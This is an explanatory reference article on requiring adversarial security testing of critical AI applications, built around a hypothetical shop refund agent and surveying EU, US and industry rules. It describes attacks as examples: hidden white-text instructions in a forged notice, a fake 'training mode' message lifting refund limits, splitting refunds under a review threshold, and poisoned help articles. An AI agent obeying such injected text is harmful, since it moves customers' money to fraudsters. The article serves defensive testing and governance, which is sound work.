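# Requiring Security Testing of Critical AI Applications Before Launch and in Production

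## What does it mean to mandate adversarial testing of an AI application?

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. Security specialists have used it on computer networks for decades, and since about 2023 companies have increasingly used it on products built on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Under a mandate, an application that could do serious harm may not launch until testers have attacked it, and they must attack it again while it is in use. The mandate can be a company's own policy, a term in a customer's contract, or a law.

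### The model and the application

A language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. An application is the whole system that people use: the model, the instructions its builders wrote for it, the tools it can use and their permissions, the data it reads, the safeguards around it and the setting in which it works. Often one organisation, the developer, makes the model and another, the deployer, builds it into an application or uses that application.

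An online shop might hand its customer support to an AI agent, a program that sends text to a model, carries out the action the model picks, and sends back the result so that the model can pick the next one. The shop rents the model from a developer. Its staff instruct the agent to be polite, check the order number, refund faulty goods bought in the last thirty days, and pass any refund above $200 to a human colleague. The agent can open customers' messages and attachments, look up an account's address and order history, and issue refunds. Refunds normally go to the card the customer paid with, but if that card has expired, the agent can send the money to a new one. It finds the current refund policy by searching a folder of help articles. Anyone with an email address can write to it.

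Suppose the developer tested the model before selling access. The model refused to help with malware, stayed polite to rude testers, and scored high on public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. These tests could not cover the refund tool, the account records or the thirty-day rule, because none of them existed in the developer's laboratory. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, that a high benchmark score helps a company choose a model, but only evaluation on the company's own data and under its own constraints shows whether the product is ready.

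Now a fraudster sends the shop's customers a forged delivery notice. White text on a white background at the bottom gives an instruction to refund the latest order to a specified new card. One puzzled customer forwards the notice to the shop and asks whether it is genuine. The software around the model combines the shop's instructions, the customer's question, the text of the notice and the account record into one long input. The model responds with a request to the refund tool, and the software carries it out. The order cost $180, so no person reviews the refund. Nothing crashed in the process, as the model followed an instruction, the tool accepted a valid request from a program with permission to make it, and the bank paid the refund.

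The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the weaknesses in such applications to that one long input. Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so anyone who can supply data can also supply instructions. NIST likens the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for a name. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Here, the fraudster cannot issue refunds but can get the agent to issue one by sending it the right words.

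A model that better resists attacks lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, which is a low bar given the number of attempts. Attacks succeeded far less often against some models than others, so deployers have good reason to choose a model carefully. They still need to test the application, because the damage a successful attack can do depends on what they have connected to the model.

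### Five ways to attack the refund agent

Direct prompt injection comes from the application's user. For example, a customer writes that the shop has switched the agent to training mode, that refund limits no longer apply, and that the agent should confirm this by refunding a certain order. The attack works if the model follows this text instead of the shop's instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read, such as the forged delivery notice. The news site The Record describes an example in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. NIST points out that the victim is often the application's own user, who in the delivery example is the customer whose refund went to a stranger. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the attack agent hijacking when the target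 is an agent that can act.

Getting the agent to leak data takes less cunning. For example, someone who knows a neighbour's order number might get the delivery address by asking the agent to "confirm" it. NIST notes that when an application feeds database rows or documents to a model, an attacker can sometimes extract them by asking for them. The shop's own instructions can leak the same way, and a thief who learns that human review begins at $200 can ask for $199 to avoid it.

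Tool misuse means using a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose. For example, a customer reports faults in five items, one after another, and the agent pays five refunds of $180, each under the limit. The security non-profit OWASP lists the ten main risks in agents, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes them as bad outcomes more than bad output. The refund case fits that description because a reviewer who read the five conversations one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

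Poisoned data corrupts what the application treats as true. For example, someone with access to the shop's help folder could edit an article to make the refund period three years, and the agent would apply that period to everyone who asks. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection because the attacker again changes material that the model reads, even though the article contains a false fact rather than a command. It cites research in which a single crafted document in such a collection was enough for several different attacks. Poison can also enter during training. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down in less than a day. NIST judges attacks on training harder to mount because the attacker must control part of the training process. They are also harder for a deployer to notice, because a deployer like the shop rents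 its model and has never seen the data used to train it.

### Tests that answer different questions

Companies check AI applications in several ways, and each way answers its own question.

| Activity | The question it answers | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Quality evaluation | Does the application do its job for ordinary users? | Staff run 500 past complaints through the agent and check the refunds |
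| Adversarial testing | Can somebody make it fail on purpose? | Testers send forged notices, false claims and trick questions |
| Penetration test | Can an authorised tester break in, within an agreed scope and time, and how far does the break-in reach? | Specialists spend two weeks trying to get from the support inbox to the account database |
| Red teaming | Can a team with an attacker's goal reach it by whatever route it finds? | A team sets out to steal $5,000 and chooses its own methods |
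| Monitoring | What is happening in live use? | Software flags a card that receives four refunds in a day |

Adversarial testing includes penetration tests, red teaming, and programs that send thousands of stored attack messages to the agent overnight. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security controls, warns that people often confuse penetration testing with vulnerability scanning. A scan only looks for known weaknesses, while a penetration tester exploits them to find out how far an attacker would get and which parts of the business would suffer. Red-team exercises are broader, and in an older edition of the CIS controls they cover an organisation's policies and processes as well as its technical defences. NIST's glossary entry *red team* and a glossary from the University at Albany (2019) both define a red team as one that imitates an adversary in order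 to improve the defence, so an exercise hardly meets their definitions if nobody uses its findings.

Quality evaluation cannot replace adversarial testing. An agent that handles 99 of 100 ordinary complaints correctly may still fail every time on a message carefully written by an attacker, and its average score on honest customers' messages won't reveal that weakness. Adversarial testing has limits too, and NIST cautions that evaluations describe a system at one moment and can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. It also cites a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A clean report therefore means that particular testers did not get in with the effort they spent. NIST still considers testing before launch worthwhile because it can close many routes and make an attack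 take more resources than most attackers will commit.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the vocabulary of red teaming to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers trained on a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems and report what needed fixing. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon created formal red teams with the broader job of challenging its own planners' assumptions.

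Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest exercise of its kind. As the term spread, its meaning broadened. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe that red teaming of generative AI often concerns the model's security, but increasingly also means provoking the model into undesired or incorrect answers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has also narrowed, because teams look for flaws in a single model and neglect the system around it, the people who use it and whether anyone should have built it. They recommend testing both the model and the full system, from the first plan to retirement.

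Because the term "red-teaming" is used so loosely, a supplier's assurance that it has red-teamed a product means little by itself. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) proposes questions that would make the assurance informative: what the team attacked, which threat model it assumed (who the attacker is and what they can reach), and what counted as success. For the shop, the team should have attacked the refund agent, not just the rented model.

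### Security and dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most advanced models also run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could give someone serious help with, say, a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. These evaluations measure what the model can do, regardless of who uses it or where. A security test of an application instead checks whether an attacker can turn that particular system against its owner or users.

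The two kinds of test can give completely different results. A small, old model that couldn't help anyone build a weapon may still give refunds to anyone who asks, and a very capable model may run a support desk that nobody manages to defraud. Experts treat the two as separate jobs. A survey of specialists in advanced AI, cited in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), asks about evaluations for dangerous capabilities and the use of external red teams as separate measures. People confuse them because the techniques overlap. A developer who wants to know whether its safeguards hold back a dangerous capability will try to jailbreak the model, meaning to talk it past its restrictions, and many of the same tricks work on a refund limit. But the shop can't learn from a developer's report on weapons knowledge whether its own application will give refunds it shouldn't.

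### From practice to mandate

Suppose the shop's security handbook recommends red teaming for new AI products. Teams with time to spare will do it, but a team launching on Monday will probably skip it without breaking any rule.

To make the recommendation a mandate, the shop has to name someone with the authority to refuse a launch, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on it. It has to define the scope precisely, for instance as every application that can move money or open customer accounts, so that the refund agent's builders cannot exempt it as only a chatbot. It has to block the agent's access to real refunds until testers have reported and the results meet a stated standard. It also needs a consequence for non-compliance, such as switching the agent off. The rule is weaker if any of these is missing. Without a consequence, for example, a busy team can launch first and promise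 to test later.

A rule that requires testing can still leave the organisation to decide how demanding the test is. In NIST's catalogue of controls for information systems, the penetration testing control, CA-8, has an enhancement that requires an independent tester or team, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture. For red-team exercises, however, the older text in STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team* leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in with the exercises it will run, so an organisation can comply by choosing undemanding ones. The launch condition can be weakened in a similar way. Rathi and Nanaiah, in *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?*, draw on experience at the IT company Infosys and advise clients to define unacceptable behaviour and measurable thresholds before the first attack, because otherwise people tend to fit the policy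 to the results.

The basic case for a mandate is that voluntary testing is uneven, because a delay falls on the team that builds the refund agent, while the losses from a theft fall mostly on the finance department and the customers. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that resistance and inertia inside their organisations weakened the work. They also draw on earlier research into what organisation theorists call decoupling, where a company adopts a safety policy but does not carry it out. The interviews can show how testing is weakened but not how often, because the sample was small, some participants were recruited through one another, and more than half had under a year's experience of the work.

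The main worry about mandates appears in the same research. When outsiders can't easily judge whether a safety practice works, organisations tend to add to the procedure and lose sight of its purpose, so a compulsory red-team exercise can become a form filed before launch. A rule can get testing from teams that would otherwise never do it, but whether they look hard for ways to steal from their own agent depends on what the rule requires them to show, and to whom.

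## Who already requires such testing?

Few laws require an online shop to test its refund agent by attacking it. The AI-specific rules now in force mostly apply to government departments or the makers of the largest models, and Europe has postponed the broader ones. The strongest requirements come from two sets of security rules, one for European finance and one for payment cards, that were written for computer systems in general.

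| Rule | Whom it binds | Must testers act as attackers? | When | Force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Not expressly, but the system must resist attacks | During development and before launch | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed interval | Law, applying since August 2025 |
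| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms; the most demanding test only for firms that authorities select | Yes, in the most demanding test | At least every three years for that test | Law, applying since January 2025 |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | Organisations that handle card data | Yes | Every 12 months and after significant changes | Contract |
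| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | No | Before deployment and during use | Binding inside government |
| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | No one; it advises banks | No | No fixed interval | Unenforceable, and leaves out generative AI |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | Organisations that adopt it | Security testing, with no fixed method | Before release and before deployment | Voluntary |
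| NIST control overlays for AI | No one yet | Undecided | Undecided | Unfinished |
| US tests of models' hacking ability | Developers that volunteer | The tests measure how well a model can attack | Before wide release | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the stand-alone kinds, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems had been preparing for a deadline of 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. Annex I covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI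 Act Implementation Timeline* puts the new date for those products in August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the end of the whole roll-out.

A company that rents a model from another company may still be a "provider" under the Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on a rented model may therefore be the assistant's provider and have to test it, even though the hospital did not train the model.

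Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and allows them to test at any point in development (European Commission, *Article 9*). They must measure the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For a system that sorts job applications, such a threshold might be that it wrongly rejects no more than one qualified candidate in a hundred. The tests must help the provider choose safeguards and confirm that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

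Article 9 does not mention attackers. Its closest requirement is to estimate the risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a provider might read as careless use by honest people. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, however, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its safeguards must address poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidential information. The list does not name prompt injection, but the broader clause on third parties would still cover a forged notice that redirects a refund, because an outsider has altered what the system does.

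Article 15 does not prescribe a test, but Articles 9 and 15 together come close to requiring an adversarial one. Article 9 requires a provider to confirm by testing that its system meets the Act's requirements, and one of those requirements is resistance to attack. A provider that has never attacked its system would have little evidence of that resistance to show a regulator. A provider could contest this inference, because both articles often use the word "appropriate", which leaves room to argue that a review of the design was enough.

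The EU AI Act also leaves open how much resistance to attack is enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Articles 15 and 55, compares the Act's terms with machine learning research, with the stated aim of informing the harmonised standards and Commission guidelines that would fill the gap. Without such a standard, a provider has to choose which attacks to test against and justify that choice.

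The Act requires high-risk systems to stay robust and secure throughout their lives, and Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process that draws on data from live use. But the only deadline the article sets for testing is the launch. A provider that tested in 2027 and never again would struggle to show that it had kept its risk management up to date, though it would not have missed a scheduled test.

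None of this is likely to bind the shop, even in December 2027, because refunding faulty goods is not among the uses that the National Law Review lists. That could change if the shop extended the agent into credit assessment, for example by letting it decide which customers may pay in instalments. The shop can still follow Article 9's order and set thresholds before testing.

### The duty on the largest models

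Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Articles 9 and 15 do not use the term "adversarial testing". The Omnibus did not postpone the Article 55 duty, which has applied since 2 August 2025.

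The AI Act's adversarial testing requirement covers few companies, because it applies only to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, and the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists adversarial testing among the additional duties for these developers. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

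Companies often fine-tune a rented model, which means training it further on their own examples. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those who modify or fine-tune a model take on a provider's obligations only in exceptional cases. So the shop could train its rented model on ten thousand old support conversations without having to test it under Article 55. This training could make the model easier to manipulate, and the developer's earlier tests would not reveal that.

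Article 55 requires testing for systemic risks, which the Act addresses at the level of the whole Union. A developer can comply by searching thoroughly for ways to misuse the model on a vast scale, without learning anything about small frauds against shops.

### Finance and payment cards

DORA is the closest European law to the mandate this reference describes, although it covers information technology in general rather than AI specifically. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. All but the very smallest must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The yearly test can be a scan, a source code review or a penetration test, so it need not always be adversarial.

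Article 26 also requires firms that the authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though an authority can ask for it more or less often. The test begins with intelligence about the groups likely to target the firm. Testers then imitate those groups' methods against the live systems that run the firm's critical functions. Detailed rules that the EU adopted in 2025 require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks. Afterward, the firm must plan how to fix what the testers found, and the authority confirms that the test met the requirements. A firm may use its own staff as testers under certain conditions, but it must use outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use them.

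Whether such a test covers an AI agent depends on the agent's job. If payments are a critical function, a bank's agent that can release them is a plausible target and a good entry point for attackers, while testers may never touch an agent that only answers questions about branch opening hours. Article 26 also requires the firm to ensure that technology suppliers take part when their services are within the scope of the test. A bank that runs its agent on a rented model would do well to arrange this in the contract, because the model's developer may otherwise see a twelve-week attack coming from the bank's account and block the account.

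PCI DSS is the rule most likely to apply to the shop today. It covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment-card data, or that could affect its security. Because the shop's agent can send refunds to a new card, customers will send it card numbers. The standard requires a penetration test from inside and outside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. The testers must examine applications as well as the network. The organisation must then fix the exploitable weaknesses they find and repeat the test to confirm the fixes. Employees may do the testing if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the systems.

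PCI DSS is a private standard, but a shop cannot easily ignore it. The card companies enforce it through the banks that process merchants' payments, and a merchant that fails to comply can have to pay charges or lose the ability to take cards. The standard exists to protect card data, which limits its usefulness to the shop. A tester following it would check whether an outsider can get the agent to reveal other customers' card numbers, but might never try to obtain a refund that nobody was owed, because that theft does not expose card data. If the shop already pays for a yearly PCI test, the cheapest improvement is probably to add the refund tool to the tester's instructions.

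American bank regulators took the opposite approach in 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published on 17 April by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve (as SR 26-2) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaces a 2011 version on how banks should check the quantitative models they rely on. It describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves both out of scope. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not an agent that talks to those applicants and moves their money.

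The guidance creates no duty, even for the models it covers. The OCC states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also announced a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, so the exclusion may not last. Despite the exclusion, a bank's ordinary duties to keep customers' money and data secure apply to an agent as they do to any other software.

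### American federal agencies

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. OMB issued it that April, replacing a Biden administration memorandum. It binds executive agencies, including the independent regulators, but does not cover national security systems. Its risk-management practices apply to "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The intelligence agencies are exempt from these practices.

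An agency must test such AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in the real world. The testers do not have to act as attackers. This omission is a little odd, because the memorandum's account of how AI goes wrong includes "adversarial evasion or manipulation", with the example of someone deliberately inducing a system to misclassify an input. An agency could reasonably say it had complied if it ran ten thousand genuine benefit claims through a new system and checked the decisions, even if it never tested any forged claims.

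The duty after launch is slightly closer to security testing. Agencies must test and periodically review their high-impact AI, where feasible, for harm to its performance and security, and their monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting where they use it. OMB sets no interval, but each agency must write a schedule for reassessing the AI's impact and say what reassessment will follow a significant modification.

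The memorandum applies to a system's AI functions, not to the entire information system around them. This boundary is awkward for an agent, because the model's choice of action would be covered but the database it opens might not be. Agencies must still authorise their information systems under separate rules, and NIST's catalogue of security controls, including its penetration-testing control CA-8, is part of that process. The risk is that one team tests the model's answers, another tests the database, and no one sends a malicious email to test whether an attack can pass through the model to the database.

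The consequence for non-compliance is stronger than the testing duty. An agency must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply, subject to some waivers and an exemption for pilots. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. The memorandum also requires someone in the agency who was not involved in the development to review the impact assessment, and a named official to sign for the remaining risk. A private company could copy these provisions almost word for word, replacing "testing" with "attack the application".

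On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order did not change the testing duties. Under its text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies need not change regulations, contracts or other documents they have already issued. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a law firm's commentary, also describes the order as a change of terminology that does not affect the reach of existing federal law.

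The memorandum was also still in use shortly before the order. In late August, the government's personnel office advised that tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* suggests that anyone searching federal documents for testing rules should now search for both "AI" and "SI". "SI" currently covers the same systems as the statutory definition of AI. That may change, because the president's science adviser has until 28 November, 60 days from the order, to submit proposed legislative wording for a separate definition.

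A second order signed that day sets up America.gov, a conversational government service where people will be able to sign in, ask questions in plain language and, where agencies allow it, complete transactions. It resembles the shop's refund agent, but on a much larger scale. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions on critical federal benefits, so parts of the service may well need testing before they open. The memorandum's present wording would not require that testing to include an attack.

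### Standards that an organisation can adopt

An organisation with no legal duty to test can still adopt an existing code or standard, which saves it from writing its own and gives customers something to check. The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, later that year, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Neither ETSI version is law in itself, but a customer can require either in a contract.

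The code is useful because it divides testing between developers and system operators, its name for the organisations that deploy AI. Developers must security-test every model or application before releasing it, and operators must test again before deployment, with the developer's support. The code marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Two of the provisions a buyer would most want are only recommendations: that the security testers be independent and suitably skilled, and that developers share their findings with operators. The shop could make both compulsory by writing "shall" into its contract. It would still have to choose the testing method and the amount of effort, because the code specifies neither.

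NIST is also developing more specific control overlays, which select controls from its general security catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans five overlays, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. The single-agent overlay would suit the shop almost exactly, but it does not exist yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline, for predictive AI, in January 2026. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to follow the president's order.

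The COSIS overlays have not yet appeared, so a supplier that claims to comply with COSIS today is claiming to comply with a plan. Until they do, an organisation can use CA-8 from the existing catalogue, choose the version that requires independent testers, and add its own requirement that the tests cover the agent's tools and the messages it reads.

### What a deployer can learn from the developer's tests

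The largest developers also test under their own rules. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each bases decisions about new models on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and on whether the company considers its safeguards sufficient. The companies can rewrite these policies. The policies cover only the developer's own models and safeguards, so they do not require anyone to test what a customer builds.

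The American government now offers a broadly similar test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has completed a framework for measuring whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework stems from an executive order of 2 June, and the tests are meant to take place before a model's wide release. Developers can decline to take part. Officials were still discussing the next steps when the article was written in early August.

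Suppose the shop's developer has volunteered for the government's test, followed its own policy and complied with Article 55. That gives the shop some reassurance, because skilled people have attacked the model, someone has written down what they found, and the developer probably has staff who will answer a report of a new attack. If the developer publishes how often testers hijacked the model through emails or web pages, the shop can also use the figures to compare suppliers, provided each supplier counted attempts in a similar way.

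A shop cannot tell from the developer's tests or the government's test how often its own AI agent would pay a fraudster. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model, or tested it behind a filter that the shop has not switched on. The government's test measures a dangerous capability, not resistance to prompt injection.

Under M-25-21, an agency that cannot see a supplier's code, model or data must test another way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the supplier test cases and obtaining the results. The first method also suits the shop well. It can write two hundred forged notices, send them to a copy of the agent that has a dummy refund tool, and count the refunds.

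The second is weaker for an agent, since the supplier would run the notices through a model without access to the shop's tools or instructions. It also reveals the test to the supplier. The memorandum warns agencies to make sure that suppliers do not train their systems on the test data, because a model trained on the questions will appear better than it is. For the same reason, the shop should keep some of its forged notices to itself.

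## Which applications should count as critical?

A company can't decide which of its AI applications need testing until it knows which ones it has. The shop knows about its refund agent because its own staff built it. It may not know that the helpdesk software it bought three years ago now has an AI feature, added in last month's update, that reads customers' messages and drafts replies.

### Making an inventory

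US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires them to include AI inside other software as well as stand-alone tools, and AI from outside suppliers as well as their own. When unsure whether to report a use, agencies should "err on the side of inclusion". A list of in-house projects alone would miss most of the government's working AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of these lists by the think tank Brookings, found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave that information.

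Each entry should describe a use, meaning a particular task the AI does. A company that uses one chatbot subscription to draft adverts and to screen job applicants has two uses, and only the screening could keep someone from getting a job. To keep the list manageable, OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as sorting incoming email or searching the agency's own information. Any of these still needs its own entry if it is high-impact.

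Agencies also record who supplied the AI, what it produces and whether it involves personal information. OMB's form has no field for the outside material the AI reads or the actions it can take without approval. A company making an inventory for security testing should add both and give each use a permanent number, because Brookings had trouble tracking some federal uses from year to year without one.

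Someone has to be responsible for the list of critical applications. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a plain-text copy of M-25-21, each agency's Chief AI Officer must maintain the inventory of AI uses, set the process for deciding which are high-impact, and track those decisions centrally. Even then, the total depends heavily on how people count, so a short first inventory is weak evidence that a company uses little AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and a spokeswoman said the change was mostly in the reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

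### What makes an application critical

Severity is how badly a failure could hurt someone, and reversibility is whether anyone could put it right afterwards. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, sorts an agent's actions into four classes of reversibility. At the shop, looking up an order has no outside effect, and software can automatically cancel a refund that the bank hasn't processed yet. Recovering money sent to a stranger's card takes effort and may fail. Revealing someone's home address to a violent ex-partner can't be undone.

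The number of people affected matters because software repeats its mistakes. A forged notice that gets a $180 refund in one conversation may work in a thousand, for a total of $180,000.

The other criteria concern how an attacker could exploit an application. Attackers can steal any private data the application can access, and they can reach the model through untrusted content, which is anything an outsider can write that the model will read. If the application can also act without approval, an attack can be over before anyone sees it.

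One simple way to combine these criteria is to call an application critical if any of the following is true:

1. A single failure could do serious harm, or do more than trivial harm that nobody can undo.
2. Smaller failures could add up to serious harm because they affect many people.
3. The application can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information or take other action without a person's approval.

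Srivastava likewise classifies a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, but sets no minimum severity for irreversible harm. Taken literally, his definition would cover an application that might send an email with a typo, because sending an email is irreversible.

The third condition is for teams that can't think of a serious failure. An application with all three features gives an outsider a way to reach the data and send it out, even if the team hasn't imagined how someone might use it. Each feature is common on its own. A spam filter, for example, reads untrusted content, but that alone doesn't make it critical.

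### Rating the harm before crediting safeguards

The refund agent shouldn't be exempt from testing just because a person reviews refunds above $200 and a filter removes suspicious text from emails. Its builders might argue that these safeguards make it non-critical, and the safeguards may work well, but without testing nobody will attack the agent to find out whether they do.

Srivastava separates inherent risk, the harm possible before crediting any safeguard, from residual risk, the harm still possible with tested safeguards in place. A good safeguard lowers residual risk but doesn't change whether the application counts as critical. In his invented example, hidden instructions in a document get a refund agent's model to request refunds above its limit, so the team adds a server check that blocks those refunds. The model still makes the requests, and only the check stops the payments. Exempting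 the agent from testing because of the check would remove the test that shows whether the check works.

Safeguards also change more easily than the harm they prevent. If a manager raises the review limit from $200 to $500 for the Christmas rush, a rating that relied on the old limit is out of date, and probably nobody will think to revise it.

One objection is that this approach over-classifies well-protected systems. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel office, made a similar complaint in August 2026. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* complained that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were holding back from AI because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously. FedScoop quotes OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, as writing that agencies too often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, even when it only complemented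 human judgement.

The objection is weaker because a critical rating only requires a team to test its application, not to stop using AI. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit adoption. A well-protected application should pass, and its owners will then have evidence of the security they had assumed.

Testing takes time, though, and a company that rated every application critical would spread its testers too thinly to find much. It can save time by testing less where earlier tests have shown that the safeguards work. A team can also lower an application's rating by removing a power instead of guarding it. If the refund agent could only draft a request, which a colleague then paid from their own account, the agent would have no power to pay. If it kept its access to the refund tool and was only instructed to ask first, the approval would be a safeguard and would not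 lower the rating.

The distinction is less clear when a payment company caps the agent's refunds at $200, because the cap both limits the agent's power and guards against misuse. Srivastava counts a limit enforced on the server as a control, so he would not let it lower the rating.

### The federal test

OMB's test in M-25-21 starts from decisions instead of attacks. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

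- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB also presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. The table groups them by subject.

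| Subject | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; robots, vehicles, and attack or defence measures that could seriously injure people; work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents; design and testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people |
| Health | Medical functions of devices; patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment; allocation of publicly insured care; health-insurance costs and underwriting |
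| Security and policing | Access to government buildings; sanctions and export controls; law-enforcement uses such as identifying suspects; risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry; biometric identification in public places |
| Speech and language | Blocking or hiding protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |
| Public services | Applications for critical benefits, eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
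| Federal employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |

The hard part is deciding when an AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. M-25-21 allows a high-impact rating whether or not a human oversees the decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies to look at what justifies the decision. OPM generally does not consider the AI a principal basis if an official independently checks the evidence and reasoning before adopting its work, but it does if the official just approves what the AI produced.

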